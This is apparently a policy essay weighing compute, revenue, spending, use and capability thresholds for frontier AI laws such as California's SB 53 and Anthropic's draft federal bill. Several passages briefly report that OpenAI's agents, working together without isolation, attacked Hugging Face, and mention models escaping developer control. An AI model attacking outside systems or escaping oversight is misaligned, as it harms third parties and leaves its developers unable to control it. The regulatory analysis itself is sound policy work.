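AI developers have a weaker reason to stay below a size threshold if they are competing to build the best model. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a company that wanted to train with 10²⁶ FLOP but stayed just below 10²⁵ could lose about 19 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge. But a company that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could cut its run to 9.8 × 10²⁴ and lose less than two percentage points. A threshold is therefore most likely to affect developers who planned to exceed it only slightly.

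If developers stayed below the threshold by cutting waste, innovation would suffer little. It could suffer more if they put off larger models for years, or chose worse methods because the law does not count them. Staying below the threshold would also make the law less effective, since distillation and longer inference can restore much of the lost capability.

The available data cannot show whether developers are avoiding either threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is just below the European threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show which side the model is on, and DeepSeek has other reasons to save compute, including its limited access to advanced chips. Researchers in France could use exact employment figures for whole populations of firms, but outsiders have no such figures for AI models, so they could miss even a real cluster just below 10²⁵.

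### Experience since the laws took effect

California's law has applied since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that neither California's law nor New York's is designed to cover small developers. When New York's law takes effect, companies that already comply with California's will have little extra to do beyond reporting incidents faster.

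There is no known case of a developer withholding or delaying a model because of SB 53. In one disputed case, OpenAI seems to have released models without doing everything it had promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of its models. If the accusation is correct, the duty to publish them did not slow the releases. But OpenAI would also have avoided part of the burden of complying, so the case provides little evidence about the burden of full compliance.

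OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that the company does not find the current requirements crippling, but it is weak evidence about smaller developers, which have less money and fewer lawyers.

Developers still face considerable uncertainty. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, were still discussing in November which companies such laws should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The law is meant to produce evidence that helps governments write better rules, so some open questions are to be expected, but companies have to spend money on compliance before they know the answers.

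The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral said they would follow the code, while Meta refused. Mistral's decision is some evidence that a company much smaller than the big American ones can manage the duties. Companies that refuse the code must still obey the law, which may cost them more.

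Some models have reached Europe late, but mostly for reasons other than size-based rules. A study by the research organisation GovAI, reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributed this to data protection rules, which apply regardless of how much compute a company uses. Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 letter cited decisions by Apple and Meta to hold back AI products in Europe, but both companies made those decisions more than a year before the systemic-risk duties applied.

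The best-known restricted release of 2026 in the United States, that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, did not result from a size threshold either.

Size thresholds may hold back innovation even though no delays are known, because a start-up that never trains a model, or a developer that quietly cancels a release, leaves no public record. A better test would compare the gap between American and European release for models above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, before and after the duties began in August 2025. Data protection rules would affect both groups, so any additional delay for the larger models after that date would be easier to attribute to the threshold. Nobody has published such a comparison, and until developers disclose their training compute, only the Commission is likely to have the figures for the larger models.

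## Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Ng's fifth premise is that duties on model building fall hardest on newcomers and so protect incumbents, and he thinks some incumbents support them for that reason. Economists have theories about how regulation can help the companies it covers, and these theories predict which companies should support a size threshold.

### How regulation can help the regulated

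The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. A few companies that each stand to gain millions of dollars will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. He listed subsidies, limits on new entrants and help against substitute products among the things an industry may want from government. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

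On this theory, AI incumbents should want a licence that newcomers would struggle to get, and restrictions on open-weight models, which are the main substitute for the services incumbents sell. A threshold that exempts newcomers would not benefit them.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a rule adds 1 cent to an incumbent's cost of serving each customer and 4 cents to a rival's. If the market price then rises by 3 cents, the incumbent earns 2 cents more per customer. The incumbent can gain this way even if the rival stays in business.

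A safety report costs the same however many customers a model has, so a rival that has already paid for one has no new reason to raise its prices. A fixed cost like this helps incumbents mainly if it discourages other companies from entering the market or leads them to leave.

Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that the company that can comply with a rule most cheaply will support it, and that company may not be the largest. A developer that already tests its models and publishes a safety plan would pay little extra under a law that required both. It would want a threshold low enough to cover its closest competitors, but would gain little from covering start-ups that take none of its customers.

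### Market concentration after Europe's privacy law

The best-known evidence that a technology law can favour large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the law's effects by tracking the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

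A week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

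The study supports Ng's claim that a law can unintentionally help the largest companies. Something similar could happen in AI if businesses prefer to buy from developers that have published a safety plan and passed an audit. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, with only minor exemptions, so a small vendor had to follow nearly the same rules as Google. The study is therefore better evidence about laws without a size threshold than about laws with one. Websites can also replace a vendor quickly, while a company that has built its product around one AI model may take longer to switch.

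### The exemption for smaller developers

The main reply to Ng is that a high compute threshold burdens incumbents and exempts nearly everyone else. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that critics of thresholds overlook what would replace them. A government that relied instead on testing for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which the article calls "a death knell for many startups".

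The Future Society estimated that extra internal tests and an outside evaluation would cost about €464,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, testing the 324 or more models that Epoch AI counted above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025 would have cost roughly €150 million, most of it for models well below the frontier.

This reply works against people who would keep the duties but choose the models some other way, but not against Ng's proposal to drop the duties on model building altogether, under which nobody would have to pay for the tests. It still weakens his fifth premise, because a law that covers only the largest developers leaves them slightly worse off, relative to everyone below the threshold, than having no law would.

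However, the newcomers that matter most to competition at the frontier are those trying to match OpenAI's or Google's models, and they will probably have to cross the size threshold. The exemption for smaller models only delays their regulatory burden. That burden is small compared with the cost of training such a model, at least while the rules mainly require disclosure. A licence would be a bigger obstacle, because a regulator could refuse it or take months to decide.

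Critics also answer that the threshold may come to cover smaller companies as training gets cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) adds that a start-up can train an expensive model with investors' money. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* therefore argues that thresholds based on compute or training cost will often fail to protect "Little Tech", the firm's name for start-ups. The point about investors' money is correct, but it matters less under the American state laws, which have a revenue test for their heavier duties.

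The other answer is that start-ups depend on models that larger companies publish. A small firm that adapts Llama has no duties of its own, but it loses a free model if the law leads Meta to stop publishing it. So an exemption for newcomers protects them only if developers above the threshold keep releasing open weights. No threshold is known to have kept a developer from doing so, and start-ups can also use strong open-weight models trained below the American threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

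Start-ups that rent closed models might pay higher prices if developers passed on their compliance costs, but the increase would be tiny for customers of a large developer. A $2 million compliance programme spread over $10 billion of revenue comes to 2 cents for every $100 a customer spends.

A market can also stay competitive under rules that exempt nobody. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to test AI. In August 2026 David Sacks, the investor who had advised President Trump on AI, compared this testing to a DMV, an American office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there faces more rules than a leading AI company did until recently. But only a handful of companies build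 frontier models, so losing one serious competitor would matter far more than losing a few restaurants.

### Which companies supported which rules

The strongest evidence for Ng's claim about motives is the testimony that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. At the time, OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world, and a licence is the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described. But Altman also told the senators that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

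TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category in its AI legislation, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system but could be used in high-risk ways, which is close to Ng's first premise. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the regulatory burden should fall on companies that apply AI to risky uses.

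Few large developers have consistently supported size-based rules:

| Rule | More favourable | More opposed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2022–2023) | No major developer campaigned for strict rules | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties; so did the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, after amendments and with reservations; Elon Musk, the head of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
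| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups that represent large technology companies |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final law | Technology trade groups; a campaign group funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz |

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the theory that size thresholds mainly protect incumbents. The investors who spoke for start-ups opposed it too, as the theory predicts, but both groups would also have opposed a bill that was simply burdensome.

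Anthropic's support fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better, because it had published a safety policy in 2023, before any of these laws required one, and so would spend less on complying than a competitor without one. But a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also have written a policy early and supported laws requiring others to do the same, so the record fits both explanations. Anthropic was also much smaller than Google or Meta in 2024, so its support for SB 1047 was hardly an example of the largest companies protecting themselves.

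Anthropic's proposed exemptions are more informative, since a company trying to keep out newcomers would want the rules to cover them. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* recommended exempting smaller developers and suggested thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or capital. By 2026 the company had raised its proposed revenue threshold to $500 million. These exemptions are evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to burden small start-ups, but they don't rule out an attempt to burden competitors its own size.

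Companies and their executives also funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws and favours light national rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest developers. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By those figures, the side opposed to stricter rules had about six times as much money.

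A more recent proposal by Amodei fits Ng's suspicion better than any of these laws do. In September 2026 he called for slowing AI development, partly through shared commitments among the leading companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf accepts that competition can make companies careless, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Unlike a duty to publish safety plans, an agreement among the leading companies could preserve their lead and spare them the cost of competing with one another.

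### What a selfish motive would show

Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that in October 2025 Sacks directly accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that this story is clearly false, because many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and researchers with no stake in those companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about their lobbying, because an executive can sincerely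 fear AI and still prefer the version of a law that suits the company.

Even if the executives were entirely cynical, a rule they support can still be good. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its smaller competitors complained that limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from the market leader, and nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand. Health groups supported the same bill because they expected it to reduce smoking. Judging whether they were right requires looking at the law's effect on smoking rather than Philip Morris's motives.

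The company's interest was still a good reason to examine the advertising limits closely. Knowing an AI company's motives likewise helps readers decide which clauses of a bill to read most carefully, especially when the company wrote the bill.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating AI. It then turned the proposals into a draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October.

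The framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might be better.

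Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and a report on their risks every six months, and hire an independent evaluator to review them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company had supported state transparency laws but no longer thought transparency was enough, and also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

The draft bill would let a court halt a model only in narrow circumstances. The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI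 models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

### The objection that the draft was too weak

Safety advocates criticised the draft as a step back from the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. Hashim (2026) sets out their three main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

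The first concerns audits. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators, but it sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. The companies they evaluate can pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Anthropic had warned of this danger in its own framework, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

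Advocates also thought the draft made it too hard to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order directly.

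The third complaint was about state law. Both bills would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules afterwards. Hashim did find Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

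These complaints describe a different kind of capture from the one Ng worries about. Lenient audits and a demanding court procedure would give the companies already covered protection from their regulator, but would not keep newcomers out of the market. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will seek this kind of protection too.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response at length. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and that the company would rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and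 open to abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use that power. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage.

Cimino compared the court procedure with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also noted that, under the workplace safety law Cimino had in mind, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

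Anthropic's position on courts is easier to defend than its position on audits. A government that can halt a model on its own authority could use the power to punish a company it dislikes, and an innocent developer would lose revenue until a court intervened. No comparable danger justifies letting evaluators certify themselves. A week later, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and that, because it would displace so much state law, it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

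### The objection that the draft would reach start-ups

Sacks wrote in a post on 17 October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks returned to the point six weeks later, on 30 November, after Amodei again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the appeal was coolly received outside Amodei's company. Sacks replied that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that smaller developers would therefore face rules meant for more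 advanced systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily.

10²⁷ is plausible for the largest models of late 2026, but developers have not published numbers that confirm it. The gap was smaller for the leading models of 2025, and GPT-5 was probably below 10²⁶, which is a good reason to choose a lower threshold.

Sacks is right that many start-ups could afford to cross 10²⁵, but the financial test matters more for them than the compute test. According to Rijo, the draft includes the $500 million revenue test. Anthropic describes the draft as a translation of its framework, which applies only to developers that meet both tests. The table applies the framework to four imaginary developers and compares it with California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

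| Developer (yearly figures) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $10 million revenue, $100 million AI research | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $10 million revenue, $200 million AI research | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | No duties |
| Software company: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $800 million AI revenue, $400 million AI research | No duties | No duties | All duties |
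| Laboratory without customers: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $3 billion AI research | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | All duties |

If the draft combines the tests as the framework does, neither start-up would be covered. The second would have fewer obligations than it has now, because the draft would displace the California law that requires it to publish reports. Anthropic's lower compute threshold would add companies like the third, which has a mid-sized model and a large business. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) counts only five companies that meet the framework's criteria today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 still concludes that latecomers would need an expensive "ticket" to enter.

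Sacks predicted what would eventually happen, and his prediction is more plausible for established software companies than for start-ups. Revenue from AI is growing much faster than inflation, so more companies will pass $500 million each year, and some of them will train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of companies covered could grow much faster if the law treated a company as a developer for fine-tuning another company's large model, which the framework leaves unclear. Anthropic could answer much of Sacks's objection by stating in the bill that original training by another company does not count toward the compute threshold.

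Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, since a law can cover too many companies and ask too little of them. But their objections weaken each other, because if evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and easiest audits, as Bullock expects, the audits would add little to the burden Sacks fears. If Congress set strict standards for evaluators, the audits would be more useful but also more expensive, and the law's exemption for smaller companies would matter more.

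## Other places to draw the line

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, largely because of how it chose which models to regulate. The bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he asked whether the state should look at a system's actual risks instead.

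He gave two main reasons. The first was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, in which case a law covering only the largest would give the public "a false sense of security". The second was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

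The first reason supports covering more models, and the second supports covering fewer uses. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the bill placed its main duties on the developer of a model. A shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill.

Newsom then asked three academics to lead an expert review. Its final report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of training (including compute), the model (its test results) or the effect on the world (its number of users). Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. If they want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent the misuse of a dangerous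 ability, they should test for that ability.

Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone, though they thought it could work as a first filter. They also advised against thresholds based on generic traits of the developer, such as headcount. A headcount threshold can miss a small company that builds an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and can include a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

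SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, followed the advice about compute more closely than the advice about developers. For the heavier duties, it added a revenue test to the compute threshold, but the test counts everything a company and its affiliates sell. The compute threshold limits the harm from such a broad test, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales stays outside the law unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

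Four questions help in comparing the alternatives: whether anyone can measure the quantity before harm occurs, whether the test catches dangerous models, whether it spares small developers, and whether companies can game it. Training compute does well on advance measurement and, for now, on sparing small developers. It is fairly hard to game without making a worse model, but it misses dangerous models that take little compute to train.

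### Number of users

Ng uses American workplace safety law as a model for making duties stricter as an application reaches more people. Bommasani and colleagues describe one of its rules, which partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. But a roofing firm with four employees must still protect them from falls and report a death. The comparison therefore supports excusing small AI companies from routine reports better than it supports excusing them from precautions.

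Regulating by number of users works best for harms that build up across a large audience. In his Senate statement, Ng gave the example of YouTube, which for years tuned its recommendations to keep people watching. This spread hateful content, and even YouTube's own employees were not widely aware of it. One bill would give researchers access to social media companies' data, and Ng wanted Congress to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. Training compute would be a poor test here, since a simple recommendation system can influence a billion people.

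The number of users also has some bearing on the risk of deliberate attacks. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to use a model for mass murder. A model with 100 users would almost certainly have none, a model with a million would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and a model with 100 million would almost certainly have several. But this arithmetic assumes that attackers are spread evenly among models. An attacker who wants a particular ability can look for a model that has it, even if few other people use that model.

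Some dangerous models have no public users. A threshold of a million users would have missed Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the OpenAI prototype behind much of the Hugging Face attack. It would also take effect too late to require precautions against theft. A company with an existing audience can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model within a day of release.

Open-weight developers may never know how many people use their models, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, because users can copy and run them privately. Even companies that can count their users may dispute who should be counted. The online clothes shop Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, and lost in court in 2025. It had argued that the Commission counted shoppers who never dealt with outside sellers. An AI company that sells its model through other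 companies' apps could make a similar argument about the people who use those apps.

### Revenue

Andreessen Horowitz prefers a revenue threshold because a start-up can train a large model with investors' money long before it has revenue. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investor there, describes start-ups with seven employees, most with doctorates in computer science and none with any knowledge of regulation. A company with substantial revenue can better afford lawyers.

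Appenzeller calls any legal threshold set as a number of operations "a time bomb". He says that the leading AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years, and expects that a hobbyist will one day be able to exceed the threshold at home. That is probably far off, because chips have also become more expensive. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at recent rates, a run of 10²⁶ operations will not cost $10,000 until roughly 2046 to 2052. Part of his objection stands, however, because the threshold will cover ordinary companies long before it covers hobbyists.

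His better argument is that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model may be unable to find out how much compute the original developer used, especially if that developer also started from someone else's model. If the law counts the compute used at every stage, the start-up then cannot calculate its total. A revenue threshold would avoid this problem, because the start-up can always calculate its revenue and an accountant can check the figure.

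A revenue threshold can also catch young companies, as a16z admits. It cites one that reached $500 million in annual run rate after about 15 months with few employees, and says California's law would put that company in the same category as Google and Meta. But run rate is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company whose sales grew steadily to that level over 15 months would have taken in only about $310 million, and California counts actual revenue in the previous calendar year. The law would also apply only if the company had trained a model above the compute threshold. The company would therefore have some warning, although if it grew fast it might still have to hire compliance staff sooner than it wanted.

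Few companies would turn away business to stay below a revenue threshold and avoid the duties. If compliance costs $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, staying below the threshold saves money only if the company gives up less than $10 million in sales. Splitting the business would not help in California, where affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold. A laboratory could more easily keep its revenue low by relying on investment and releasing nothing, and it might do so for reasons unrelated to the law.

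Revenue is a sensible way to decide who can afford an expensive duty. Its main weakness is that it does not measure danger, which makes it a poor way to decide which models need that duty. A laboratory can train, test and lose control of a model before it has sold anything.

### Spending on research

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan also propose regulating companies rather than models, but based on their spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending lets the law apply before training starts. A spending test also covers laboratories that a revenue test could miss because they have no customers, since they still have to pay for chips and researchers.

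A threshold of $1 billion in AI spending would exempt nearly all start-ups. A $2 million compliance programme would cost the smallest company covered 0.2% of its AI budget. Because the measure is specific to AI, it also avoids much of the Californian experts' objection to generic tests of company size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for looking at the company as a whole. A developer may fail to screen employees who could sabotage its safety systems, or may let a foreign government steal a training method not yet used in any model. Dozens of small models working together may be more dangerous than one large model, even if each took little compute to train. They compare AI with banking, where one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug once because its chemistry does not change after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer keeps changing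 its models and the systems around them.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well, because it depended on many agents working together and on OpenAI's failure to isolate them from each other. A law aimed at OpenAI as a company could have required better isolation, regardless of whether the prototype exceeded a compute threshold.

Regulating the company also avoids some awkward definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer's compute total should include generating artificial training data or repeating work after a training run crashes. If a model keeps learning while people use it, a law based on model size would have to say when training ends. A law that covers the company could require a report every few months on any new dangerous abilities, without defining what counts as a new model.

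Some supporters of a spending threshold expect it to need fewer updates because leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of leading companies does change slowly, but their budgets change faster. Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on computing rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion threshold might not have covered the company in 2023, and it may cover many more companies in 2030 than it does now.

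A developer could try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt by one of the few frontier developers would be obvious. They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier became able to help make a biological weapon, they say, a law on large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to the risk that such a law would leave. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help, so Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour investing heavily in defences.

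### Context of use and training data

Newsom suggested looking at where people use AI and whether it handles sensitive data. The first test, of context, can cover a weak model that decides who gets a loan, which any test of the developer's size would miss, and exempt a powerful model while people use it to write birthday cards. An employer or bank knows what a system is for before using it, so the context test can be used to identify ordinary harms in advance.

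Regulating AI by use may not spare small firms, because the number of uses is so large. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. Read literally, the bill could have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. A narrower list of uses would reduce that burden, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their systems as only advising the person who makes the decision.

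A test of context also depends on users obeying it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that a government has no way to make users obey limits on use, let alone the AI systems themselves. This is too sweeping for a bank, since a government can inspect its records and revoke its licence. But the objection is fair when someone runs an open-weight model at home to plan an attack.

"Sensitive data" can mean the medical records a hospital's system reads, or the material a developer uses to train a model. A test based on training data would suit biology better than most alternatives. A developer chooses its data before training, so it would know in advance whether the law applied, and the law would cover a small model trained on the genes of dangerous viruses, however little compute the training used.

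Such a test should apply whenever the training data includes particular sequences, whatever their share of the data. Otherwise a developer could escape it by adding other data, as it could under President Biden's order. But outsiders usually cannot see what a developer trained on, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may fail to comply if they alone determine whether a law covers them. Someone could also take a published model that was trained without the sequences and train it further on them. And the test would cover many university laboratories that study viruses to make vaccines, so the duties it imposes would have to be light or its list of sequences short.

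### What a model can do

A capability threshold depends on how a model performs in tests, such as how well it finds and exploits software weaknesses. It comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Bommasani and colleagues compare it with the American limit on lead in children's products, where a laboratory measures the lead and the size of the toy does not matter.

OpenAI's reasoning models show why testing capabilities could be better than measuring compute. The small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, but probably took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule based on a good test of coding or hacking would have treated the two alike.

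However, a developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, and by then the developer already has something worth stealing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that people still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. If duties began only when a developer found a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason not to look. A government would therefore have to require the tests, and would need another rule to determine who must run them.

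In its comments on a draft of the Californian report, LawAI recommended using compute as the first filter and capability tests as a complement. The compute filter matters most for small developers, who could least afford to test every model. Dangerous small models would still escape testing unless officials could order a test on other grounds, such as the training data or a report from researchers.

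A capability threshold could also be harder on open-weight developers than a compute threshold is. As an article in Lawfare explained in July 2026, officials reviewing a closed model can consider its built-in safeguards, but they cannot rely on safeguards in an open one. An open-weight model might therefore have to lack the dangerous ability entirely. That requirement would be reasonable for the ability to help create a plague, but much harder to justify for the ability to find software flaws, which defenders also need.

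*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government set public hazard levels for AI. They would be modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs, with stronger precautions required at each successive level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would have six months to publish them, which is short given how little agreement there is on the tests.

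### The classified test of June 2026

The US government has already adopted a capability threshold, but it covers only hacking and is set through a classified process. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, does not specify a number of operations. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

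Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the government gets its 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, whom officials can help choose.

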